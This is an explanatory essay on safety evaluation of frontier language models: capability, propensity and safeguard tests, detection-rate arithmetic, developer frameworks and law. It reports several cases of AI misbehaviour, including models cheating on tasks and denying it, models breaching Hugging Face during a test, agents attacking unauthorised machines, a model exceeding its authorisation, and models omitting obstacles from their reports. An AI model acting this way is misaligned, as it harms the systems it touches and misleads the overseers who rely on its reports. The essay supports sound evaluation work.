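# Why reliable safety evaluation of frontier language models matters more as deployment stakes rise

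## What a safety evaluation is

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model, or a product that contains one, could cause serious harm. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and independent groups run their own. Researchers typically give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR explained in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. A behavioural evaluation judges a model only by its outputs and actions under chosen conditions. White-box evidence comes instead from the model's weights or from its internal states as it runs.

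### Models, chatbots and agents

The models at issue are mostly large language models. Developers train them on enormous collections of text, which produces a large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Because nobody writes these numbers by hand, developers learn what a new model can do largely by trying it out, and they have often found abilities they did not foresee.

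A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) also requires the model to differ from existing ones in scale, design or mix of abilities, because researchers understand novel models less well. Some later usage is broader, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also counts the agents and robots that developers build on such models.

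A model is only one part of a product. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. A chatbot answers a message and waits for the next one. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a file store and a command line, that takes many steps towards a goal with little human intervention. The model proposes an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the agent finishes or somebody stops it.

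A chatbot mostly produces text that a person still has to act on. An agent with a command line can act on its own, so a test of the model alone can miss what the agent would do. Testing practice has been slow to adjust. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, lists only four with their own system card, which is the report a developer publishes with a model, including its safety test results.

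### Capability, propensity and safeguards

An evaluation can address three separate questions about a model's part in a cyberattack, such as a break-in to a hospital's network.

A safety evaluation can measure capability, meaning what the model can do when testers try hard to draw it out. For cyberattacks, Shevlane and colleagues include finding vulnerabilities, writing code that exploits them and evading detection once inside. In work known as elicitation, a testing team might build a practice network, give the model hacking tools and improve its performance with better prompts or extra training. The team may also use a version of the model that rarely refuses. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, explains that safety training masks skills that even an attacker with few resources could reach through a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round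 the model's protections. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a capability unless the team tried hard to elicit it.

Propensity is what a model tends to do under given conditions, as opposed to what it is able to do. To test it, a team might give an agent an ordinary job and watch whether it breaks into any systems without being asked. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a related tendency, cheating, by giving five frontier models cyber tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. A capability score alone could have hidden this, because a task completed by cheating can look like a success.

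Finally, a safety evaluation tests whether the safeguards hold. A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent harm from a model, such as refusal training, an output filter or an access limit. A stranger who wants help with the hospital break-in might try to get past these by disguising the request as coursework. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a test of what it would cost an attacker to get four leading models to assist reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under identical conditions, the safeguards on two models held, and those on the other two were broken for under $300 each.

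A model can be safe in one respect and dangerous in another. It may be expert at hacking and never attack anything unprompted, yet still help any criminal who words the request well. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of how agents behave under pressure, found that general capability was largely unrelated to safety propensity, so a developer cannot infer one from the other. Even when safeguards test well, the harm from an occasional failure depends on the model's capability. For this reason, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, developers measure the upper limit of a dangerous capability before they add protections, and test again once the protections are in place.

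### One evaluation, step by step

The following example of the propensity question uses invented numbers. A company wants an agent to check its network for security holes. A testing team has to find out whether the agent tests only the machines it has permission to test.

The team starts by defining the property. "Attacks machines outside its permission" leaves open whether a harmless scan of a forbidden machine counts, or a single guessed password. The team decides that scans do not count and that any attempt to log in or run an exploit does. A stricter definition would produce a higher rate for the same agent. The team also has to consider construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property its makers say it measures.

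The team then writes 500 scenarios, each with a simulated network, a job, a list of permitted machines and one forbidden machine that would make the job easier. The team also has to decide how strongly to tempt the agent. If the instructions come close to ordering the agent to succeed by any means, the team learns that the agent can use the forbidden machine, but little about how often it would in normal work. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a study of agents' propensities, draws this distinction when it classes an earlier test of scheming (covert pursuit of a goal that the developers did not intend) as evidence of capability, because that test strongly nudged the agent.

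The team then chooses the agent's tools, a command line and a scanner, and writes a prompt that tells the agent whom it works for. It also decides whether the prompt mentions the limits once or several times. Small choices like these can change the results. Anthropic reported in *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) that relabelling the options from (A) to (1), or adding a space before the answer, could change accuracy on a popular multiple-choice test by about 5%.

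A language model's output is partly random, so the same scenario can end differently on a second try. To stay within budget, the team runs each scenario only 4 times, for 2,000 runs in total. If the agent goes wrong in one run out of 20 on some scenario, there is about an 81% chance that the failure won't appear in any of four independent runs (0.95 to the fourth power).

A person, a program or another model then grades the 2,000 logs. In this example, the grader is a model, and it flags 36 runs. Two engineers read those 36 and discard 6 because the permission list was ambiguous. They also read a random 200 of the 1,964 unflagged runs and find one attack that the grader missed. That rate suggests about 10 missed attacks among the 1,964, though an estimate based on one case is very uncertain.

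The engineers should also check whether the agent did any work, because an idle agent never attacks a forbidden machine. Anthropic once saw some of its models score 0, meaning no bias, on a test of social stereotypes, and took this for progress. A colleague who had helped develop the test then asked whether the models were answering the questions at all, and they were not.

The team can now compute a rate, and it has several to choose from:

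- the grader's 36 flags in 2,000 runs give 1.8%;
- the 30 confirmed attacks give 1.5%;
- the confirmed attacks plus the estimated 10 misses give 2.0%;
- if the 30 confirmed attacks fall in 12 scenarios, 2.4% of scenarios produced at least one.

None of these is a mistake, but a reader needs to know which one the team reported. The unit can make a much bigger difference than it does here. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes results from public competitions to break models' safeguards. In one set of results covering 26 models, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, but about 26% of participants (1,179 of 4,508) succeeded at least once.

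The last step is to use the results from the 500 simulated networks to infer how the agent will behave in conditions the team did not test. If the company runs 50,000 jobs a month and the 2.0% rate carries over, the agent will attack a forbidden machine in about 1,000 of them. More runs of the same scenarios cannot show whether the rate will carry over, because that depends on how closely the scenarios resemble the company's jobs and on whether the agent behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness.

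Alex Mallen, of the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure evaluation results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test, but he also sees fairly strong evidence that current systems are not gaming their tasks for the sake of some very long-term goal. Most risk evaluations lean towards underestimating the worst case, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). This is to be expected, since testers can record only the failures they manage to provoke.

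### From a rate to a verdict

An evaluation needs a threshold to turn a rate into a verdict. Frontier developers set such thresholds in their safety policies, mostly for capabilities. In the example, suppose the team flags any agent that attacks forbidden machines in more than 1% of test runs, and an agent "has the problem" if it would do so in more than 1% of real jobs. The team can then be wrong by flagging an agent that doesn't have the problem or by failing to flag one that does.

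Imagine that it tests 100 different models as agents, of which 20 have the problem.

| | Has the problem (20 models) | Does not have it (80 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Test flags the model | 16 detected | 8 false alarms |
| Test passes the model | 4 missed | 72 correctly passed |

The detection rate is the probability that a test flags a model that has the problem. Here the test flags 16 of 20 such models, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags a model without the problem, which is 8 out of 80, or 10%.

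A buyer is likely to want to know how far to trust a pass, which neither figure measures. Of the 76 models that passed, 4 have the problem, about 5%. If 50 of the 100 models had it, the same test would have missed 10 and correctly passed 45, so 18% of the models that passed would have the problem. The test's error rates are the same in both cases, but a pass is weaker evidence that a model is free of the problem when the problem is more common.

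Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. At 0.5%, the team would catch more bad models but also hold back more sound ones. Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may prefer to send too many models for further assessment, since missing a harmful capability is worse than doing extra testing. That reasoning is sound when a false alarm only leads to another round of tests, but weaker when a false alarm delays a useful product. Safeguards involve a similar tradeoff, because a model that refused every request would never help an attacker but would be useless to everyone else. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore introduces an index that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

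In practice, the team doesn't know in advance whether a model has the problem they are testing for. To estimate a detection rate, researchers need models they know have the problem, either because they planted it or because it later showed up in use.

### How the field took shape

Researchers were already measuring bias, truthfulness and toxicity in language models when Shevlane and colleagues proposed in May 2023 that models also be evaluated for extreme risks. The group came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and non-profits. They asked for tests of dangerous capabilities and tests of "alignment", meaning a model's propensity to use its capabilities for harm. They included resistance to malicious users under alignment, but the Frontier Model Forum later put safeguards in a separate category.

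ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, had already tested GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release to see whether the models could spread and sustain themselves without human help. The 2023 paper called evaluation one of the main tools for assessing AI risk, but it advised against relying on behavioural evaluations alone, because a model aware of its situation could deliberately behave well during a test. Developers might also trust the results too much and release risky models.

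Anthropic published an account of evaluation in practice that October. One of its best engineers had spent a full week implementing the stereotype test, and the company had compared it with similar tests for months before deciding it was a good measure. It also tried a collection of 204 evaluations by outside contributors, but found bugs in some and abandoned the collection as unwieldy. It described red-teaming, in which people deliberately search for ways to make a model misbehave, as still "more art than science". The company concluded that robust evaluations are extremely difficult to build and that effective governance of AI depends on them. Nearly three years later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still described the science of evaluating frontier systems as not fully mature.

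### The argument in four premises

The case for treating this as urgent runs as follows.

1. The stakes of deploying frontier models are rising.
2. Developers, governments and customers rest major decisions on the results of safety tests.
3. Those results are mostly behavioural.
4. Behavioural tests have errors, and the same error costs more as the stakes rise.

**Conclusion:** making the tests reliable is a core technical problem in the safe deployment of AI.

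Simple arithmetic illustrates the fourth premise. Let *p* be the share of models with a given problem, *d* the detection rate and *H* the harm from releasing one such model. The expected harm from missed problems, per model tested, is *p* × (1 − *d*) × *H*. With the numbers in the table, this is 0.2 × 0.2 × *H*, or 0.04*H*. If *H* grows tenfold and nothing else changes, the expected harm also grows tenfold. Testing alone can offset this only if the miss rate falls from 20% to 2%, which means a detection rate of 98%. Flagging more models could raise the detection rate, but it could also hold back more models wrongly. Those mistakes also do more harm as models become more capable, because a more capable model is usually more useful.

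A critic could argue from the formula that a mediocre test would suffice if *p* or *H* fell fast enough. Better training could lower *p*, and tighter limits on what agents are allowed to access could lower *H*. But developers would still need to know that *p* had fallen, which mostly requires more evaluation.

One could accept these premises and still object that the problem isn't technical. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, a non-profit, told NPR that outside evaluators have to rush because AI companies hold all the bargaining power, and he wants the law to require third-party evaluations. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biology skills, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra before its public release, but according to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Better methods would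 not have given SecureBio the other 16 days. Longer access would let evaluators run more scenarios and elicit more from a model, but they would still have to work out what the results imply for settings they never tried.

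## What raises the stakes of deployment

In the first premise, "stakes" means expected harm, the harm that a model's failures would cause on average over a period of use. Bengio and colleagues describe AI risks by their severity and likelihood. For a model in use, it helps to split likelihood into three parts:

**expected harm = number of uses × failure rate × share of failures nobody catches in time × average severity**

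The agent in the earlier example runs 50,000 jobs a month and attacks a forbidden machine in 2.0% of them, or 1,000 times. Suppose the company's monitoring stops 95% of these attacks before they do damage, and each of the other 50 costs $2,000 to fix. The expected harm is then $100,000 a month. If the company cuts back its monitoring and stops only half of the attacks, the expected harm rises to $1 million a month, even though the agent hasn't changed.

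A safety test before release mostly estimates the failure rate. The other three factors depend on what developers and customers do afterwards, such as signing up more people, connecting more systems or dropping a review step. Expected harm is the product of the four factors, so doubling each one raises it sixteenfold.

### More users and more firms

OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying customers in December 2026, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). The earliest OpenAI figure that the Chinese technology site IT之家 lists in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) is 100 million weekly users in November 2023. The number of weekly users therefore grew about twelvefold in about three years. A failure that affected one user in a million each week would have affected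 about 100 people then and would affect about 1,200 now.

The number of uses has probably grown even faster. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people use the product more often over time, and for more kinds of task. Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, said that early users mostly wanted help with writing and code but that people now also ask about health and finance, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. A wrong answer about a medicine can do more harm than a clumsy paragraph, so this shift also makes the possible errors more severe.

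Growth in use can also change the failure rate. Bengio and colleagues estimate that adoption is still below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Many future users will therefore have languages and circumstances that current tests may not cover.

Estimates of how many businesses use AI vary widely with the firms surveyed and the wording of the question. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of US businesses used any AI from December 2025 to May 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly nine in ten respondents to McKinsey's global survey said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function. The Census Bureau surveys employers of every size, while more than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations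 with over $1 billion in annual revenue. The Census Bureau also changed its question in November 2025, as the Federal Reserve (2026) notes, and now asks about AI use in any business function rather than only in producing goods or services.

The McKinsey survey shows that the use of agents is growing mainly among large organisations. The share of them scaling agents in at least one function rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share of smaller organisations doing so stayed at 22%. The Russian business outlet Инк reports that only about 15% of 501 executives surveyed by Deloitte said their firms made large-scale, coordinated use of several agents, and that firms were expanding mostly in low-risk, repetitive work such as customer support and IT.

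All of these figures are self-reported. The Census Bureau's are the most representative, but *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 10% of the businesses the Bureau contacted responded during the months when it asked in detail about AI. Of the firms that used AI, 66% used it solely to help with existing tasks, without replacing any or creating new ones. The number of firms that "use AI" is therefore a poor measure of how many have given it work that could do serious harm.

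### Longer tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete, based on how long the task takes people. It published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026), citing a report in The Information, writes that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

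These results come mostly from tasks whose answers a computer can check. Models did much worse when METR tested them on work that calls for judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues from internal OpenAI and Google data that agents manage far shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark implies, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, the week-long figure overstates how much unsupervised work agents can do well. Customers may still assign them longer tasks, and agents may fail more often on tasks beyond their abilities.

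A task that an agent fails to finish may do no harm at all. Length matters for safety mainly because a longer task gives the agent more chances to do something harmful along the way. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful action at each step, independent of the other steps. Over *n* steps, the chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − 0.999 to the power *n*:

| Steps in the task | Chance of at least one harmful action |
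|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% |
| 500 | 39% |
| 2,000 | 86% |

The steps in a real task aren't independent, since an agent may notice a mistake and undo it, or build on it and make things worse. But an agent could still fail very rarely in a test of 20-step tasks and more often when customers use it for 2,000-step tasks.

Long tasks also make failures harder to catch. A user can check a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but someone who reviews a week of a model's work at the end may find a harmful action only after it has taken effect.

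### Access to real systems

An agent's permissions limit the damage it can do. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced personal agents called dots, which run all the time and act without a prompt. According to Mediasat, each dot has its own computer in the cloud and, with the user's permission, can sign in to websites using stored passwords. It can also make purchases, but the user has to confirm every payment, which gives them a chance to catch a mistake before money is lost. An agent signed in to an account might still do damage without spending anything, for instance by deleting files or sending a private document to the wrong person.

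Cisco, which makes networking equipment, says that 32,000 of its employees have worked with agents and that it wants 70% of its products to be written entirely by AI by the end of 2027, according to Инк. Its president, Jeetu Patel, acknowledged that the question of who is responsible for an agent's actions remains unresolved. A flaw in a network product can affect every customer that installs it, so the severity of an agent's mistake depends on how widely its code is used as well as on what the agent itself can access.

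Some health-care organisations use coding agents to build software they would otherwise have bought. Tinkoff and colleagues found that respondents in technology and health care reported this most often, although only 47 of those who answered worked for health-care providers or payers. A hospital that does this also takes on testing that a supplier might have done.

### Failures that nobody catches in time

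This factor is the hardest to measure, because unnoticed failures don't appear in records. Surveys of how much human review firms keep give only indirect evidence. In August 2026, VentureBeat asked 140 of its readers and panel members about changes that agents make to live software. Among those whose organisations deploy agents, 32% already let some low-risk changes through on automated test results alone, and another 24% were working towards this (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). The combined share was 56%, down from 75% in July, so firms may be growing more cautious, but each survey used a separate, self-selected sample.

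Other surveys suggest that most firms tightly restrict what agents can do. In a study of large US companies by the research firm PYMNTS, 89% used agents, but 78% would limit them to reading company directories. Tata Consultancy Services surveyed more than 1,300 executives and found that only 10% of organisations let agents make decisions in several business functions without human approval, according to Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека*.

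Internal testing and review often let at least one failure through. In the VentureBeat survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test AI before deployment said that at least one agent or feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers within the past year. The figure doesn't show how often these failures happen, since a firm with one in a million jobs counts the same as a firm with one a week.

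### Many copies of one model

When many organisations use the same model, they can all fail at once. If 1,000 hospitals each use a different scheduling tool, and each tool has an independent 1% chance of breaking down in a given month, an average of 10 hospitals have a breakdown each month, and the number almost never exceeds 30. If all 1,000 instead use the same model, which has a 1% chance each month of receiving an input that breaks every copy, the average is still 10 hospitals a month, but in most months none fail, and occasionally all 1,000 fail together.

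A hospital whose tool fails alone can send patients to its neighbours or borrow their staff, but it can do neither when their tools have failed too. Each failure therefore does more harm when the tools fail together, so the expected harm is higher even though the average number of failures is the same.

Shared models can also weaken review. If a company uses one copy of a model to check another copy's work, the checker may miss a mistake because it has the same flaw that caused it. But a developer that finds the flaw can fix it for every customer at once, which 1,000 separate suppliers could not do.

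### When a test is good enough to justify release

Suppose a developer has a model with a 5% chance of being unsafe. Releasing a safe model is worth 1, releasing an unsafe one costs *L*, and withholding the model is worth 0. The developer has a test with a 10% false-alarm rate and a detection rate of *d*, and it will release the model only if it passes. There are three possible outcomes:

- the model is safe and passes, with probability 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, and the developer gains 1;
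- the model is unsafe and passes, with probability 0.05 × (1 − *d*), and the developer loses *L*;
- the test flags the model, and the developer withholds it and gains nothing.

On average, releasing after a pass is worth 0.855 − 0.05 × (1 − *d*) × *L*. This is better than withholding when it is above zero, which requires the detection rate *d* to be higher than 1 − 17.1/*L*.

| Cost of releasing an unsafe model (*L*) | Average value of releasing without a test | Detection rate needed to release after a pass |
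|---|---|---|
| 50 | −1.55 | 65.8% |
| 100 | −4.05 | 82.9% |
| 1,000 | −49.05 | 98.3% |
| 10,000 | −499.05 | 99.8% |

The test in the earlier table of 100 models has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. A pass lowers the chance that the model is unsafe from 5% to about 1.2%, but when *L* is 100, the developer needs that chance to be below about 1.0% to deploy. It should therefore withhold the model whether or not it passes. Higher stakes can thus make a mediocre test useless for deciding whether to deploy, even though the result is still informative about the model.

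The same test can also be useless when the stakes are very low. If *L* is below about 2.4, the developer does better to release the model untested, because the losses from false alarms exceed the losses the test prevents. The test is worth running when *L* is between about 2.4 and about 85. Above that range, the developer needs a better test or a way to reduce *L*.

*L* measures harm relative to the benefit of a safe release. Ten times as many users would often multiply both harm and benefit by ten, leaving *L* and the required detection rate unchanged. The loss from each wrong decision would also be ten times as large, so the developer would have reason to spend more on testing. But the required detection rate rises only when harm grows faster than benefit, as it might when agents gain access to bank accounts or firms stop reviewing the agents' work.

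The calculation leaves out a lot. Withholding a useful model usually means losing its benefits, which would lower the required detection rate, and a developer can often repair a flagged model and test it again. The required rate also depends heavily on the 5% figure. At 1%, a detection rate of about 11% would be enough when *L* is 100. Nobody knows *L* precisely for the most serious harms, and a developer that can only place it between 100 and 1,000 knows only that it needs a detection rate between 83% and 98%.

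### The objection that safety is not a property of a model

In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example is phishing, in which an email tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harmful part is the web page or attachment, which the model writing the email has no access to. A developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, in tools such as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

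McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that traditional safety engineering assesses a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, whereas work on frontier AI typically looks at dangers that don't depend on a particular application. Snover, in *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, imagines a system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". That system can only label food, however capable the model inside it is.

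The stakes formula supports much of this argument because three of its four factors depend on who uses a model and what surrounds it. The fourth, the failure rate, also varies with the setting. If the network in the earlier example physically separated the forbidden machines, the agent's 2.0% rate would fall to zero without any change to the model. Testing the model alone therefore can't show whether a deployment is safe.

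But the objection is weaker for harms that don't come from misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor say their essay is mainly about misuse and its argument applies less strongly to many other failures, such as accidents. An agent that attacks machines it was told to leave alone isn't missing any context, because its instructions list the permitted machines. Even for misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues that some protections make sense in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that the choice takes judgement in each case.

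Agents have also changed the phishing example since 2024. An agent that writes the email, builds the fake web page and sends the link has much of the context that a text generator lacked. It could recognise the scheme and refuse, and a tester could check whether it does. An attacker might still divide the work among several agents so that none sees the whole plan, so the original point can still apply.

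Developers who accept the objection should change what they test, but they still need reliable tests just as much. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want red-teaming to give early warning of what attackers will be able to do with new models, so that others can prepare defences. If those tests miss a capability, the people who run the email scanners will prepare for the wrong attacks. A developer that sells one general-purpose model to thousands of customers also can't examine every setting in advance. To work out its own risk, each customer will need to know how often the model fails.

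### Limiting access instead of improving tests

A more practical objection is that developers can lower the stakes directly. If they release a model to a few customers, restrict its permissions and monitor what it does, an imperfect test may be good enough. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

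If monitoring stops 90% of the failures that would otherwise do damage, *L* falls from 1,000 to 100, and the required detection rate falls from 98.3% to 82.9%. Adding a monitor may well be easier than raising a test's detection rate by that much. Narayanan and Kapoor think that spotting misuse afterwards is far easier than building safety into a model, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account, while the model has to judge each request as it arrives. But they add that developers have published little reliable evidence of how well their monitoring works.

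This approach moves part of the measurement problem to the monitor, because the developer can claim the lower *L* only if tests show that the monitor stops 90% of failures. Catching a fraudster after 200 messages can prevent the next 2,000, but late detection doesn't help when the harm comes from a single irreversible action. Limiting the number of customers reduces the benefit along with the harm and may leave *L* unchanged. Narrower permissions are a better way to lower *L* if they remove the most dangerous actions and leave most of the useful ones.

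Limits on customers also can't prevent harm that happens before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that external deployment is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims would already cause harm during training or internal tests. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports his remark alongside the July 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out during a safety test. A developer therefore has to decide how far to trust a model before its own staff start testing it, when the developer has the least evidence.

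## Decisions that rest on test results

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* restricts what the company may do with a model that reaches either of two levels of dangerous capability, High or Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs.

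OpenAI may still release a model that reaches either level, but it must first build protections and judge them good enough.

### How OpenAI came to rate GPT-6 Astra Critical

A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

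In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, gives the evidence that settled the question. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

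The team in the earlier example flagged any agent that went wrong in more than 1% of runs. The Critical conditions set no such threshold. They use words like "many" and "hardened", and somebody at OpenAI had to decide that success against a browser and an operating system was enough to represent many critical systems.

OpenAI resolved that doubt cautiously, which is easier to do with a capability than with a safeguard. A developer unsure whether a model is dangerous can assume it is and add protections, but it can't assume those protections will fail without withholding the model. Once OpenAI had rated Astra Critical, the release therefore depended on tests of the model's safeguards and propensities.

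### From the rating to the access limits

OpenAI had to guard against people misusing Astra and against Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for.

On misuse, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model's refusals, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also uses classifiers (smaller models that detect and block harmful content) and watches for suspicious accounts. Still, refusals alone would have been a weak basis for giving everyone the full model.

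To test for unrequested actions, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation during which its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and planted tempting targets around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went for those targets in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI's launch page from two days later, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra for a similarly described test, so Sol's rate probably depends on details of the set-up.

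OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI planned to extend that access to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI was therefore deciding which abilities each group of users would get, as well as whether to release the model.

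This caution can disrupt ordinary customers' work. The safeguards may mistake legitimate work for misuse, even when it has nothing to do with cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). ChatGPT may then ask the user to review the action, but if a customer's own software sent the task to the model, the task stops.

The Critical rating also changed how OpenAI worked internally. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and delayed its large frontier training run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra and similar models now undergo an alignment evaluation that can block OpenAI's staff from using them. This partly addresses Hobbhahn's concern about harm before release. In October, the UK's AI Security Institute also called for risk management to start earlier in development.

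### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

In late September OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal alignment tests. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. The High and Critical levels concern capability, so they could not have decided this case. OpenAI instead judged the model's propensities against its own expectations.

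OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. It released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, on 17 November. It had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, this time without internet access. According to the system card passages Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is also rated Critical for cybersecurity and is the first model OpenAI has released to reach High for AI self-improvement.

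According to the same passages, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles one of the two faults for which OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, so that fault may not have been fully fixed. GPT-6.2 may still be much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect, but the model OpenAI released did worse than the one customers already had.

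### A written argument instead of a promised pause

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model. It dropped that promise in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 2026, and now uses test results in a written argument about the model's risks.

There is a reasonable case for replacing fixed thresholds with written arguments. Suppose a developer promises to pause if an agent fails more than 20 of 2,000 test runs, or 1%. If the agent's true failure rate is exactly 1%, whether it crosses that threshold depends largely on luck. In a written argument, the developer can consider how close the result was, how realistic the scenarios were and what other evidence there is.

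But no particular result obliges the company to stop, and the argument's writers work for the company that wants to release the model. Outsiders can check fairly easily whether a test result crossed a numerical threshold and whether the developer then kept its promise. To check a long argument, they need the underlying evidence and the expertise to judge it. OpenAI's approach partly shares this weakness, since its staff must judge when safeguards have "sufficiently" reduced a risk.

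### What the law requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a legal category for the most capable ones. Their developers must evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. Developers must also assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

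The Commission may also evaluate models itself. In its comments on draft rules for using this power, the Future of Life Institute (2026) notes that the Act mentions access through a software interface and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The draft would add access to the model's weights and to everything the developer's employees can see. Officials could then look for risks that never show up in the model's answers.

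In the United States, Illinois SB 315 will require independent audits from 2028.

NPR nevertheless reported in autumn 2026 that no law mandated third-party evaluations, which was true of the laws then in force. Article 55 requires an evaluation but lets the developer carry it out, and the Illinois audits had not begun. An audit also might not involve testing a model, because an auditor can check whether a company followed its procedures without running the model.

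The EU's Code of Practice requires independent assessments in some situations, according to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025). But signing the Code is voluntary, and companies that don't sign can show in other ways that they comply with the EU AI Act.

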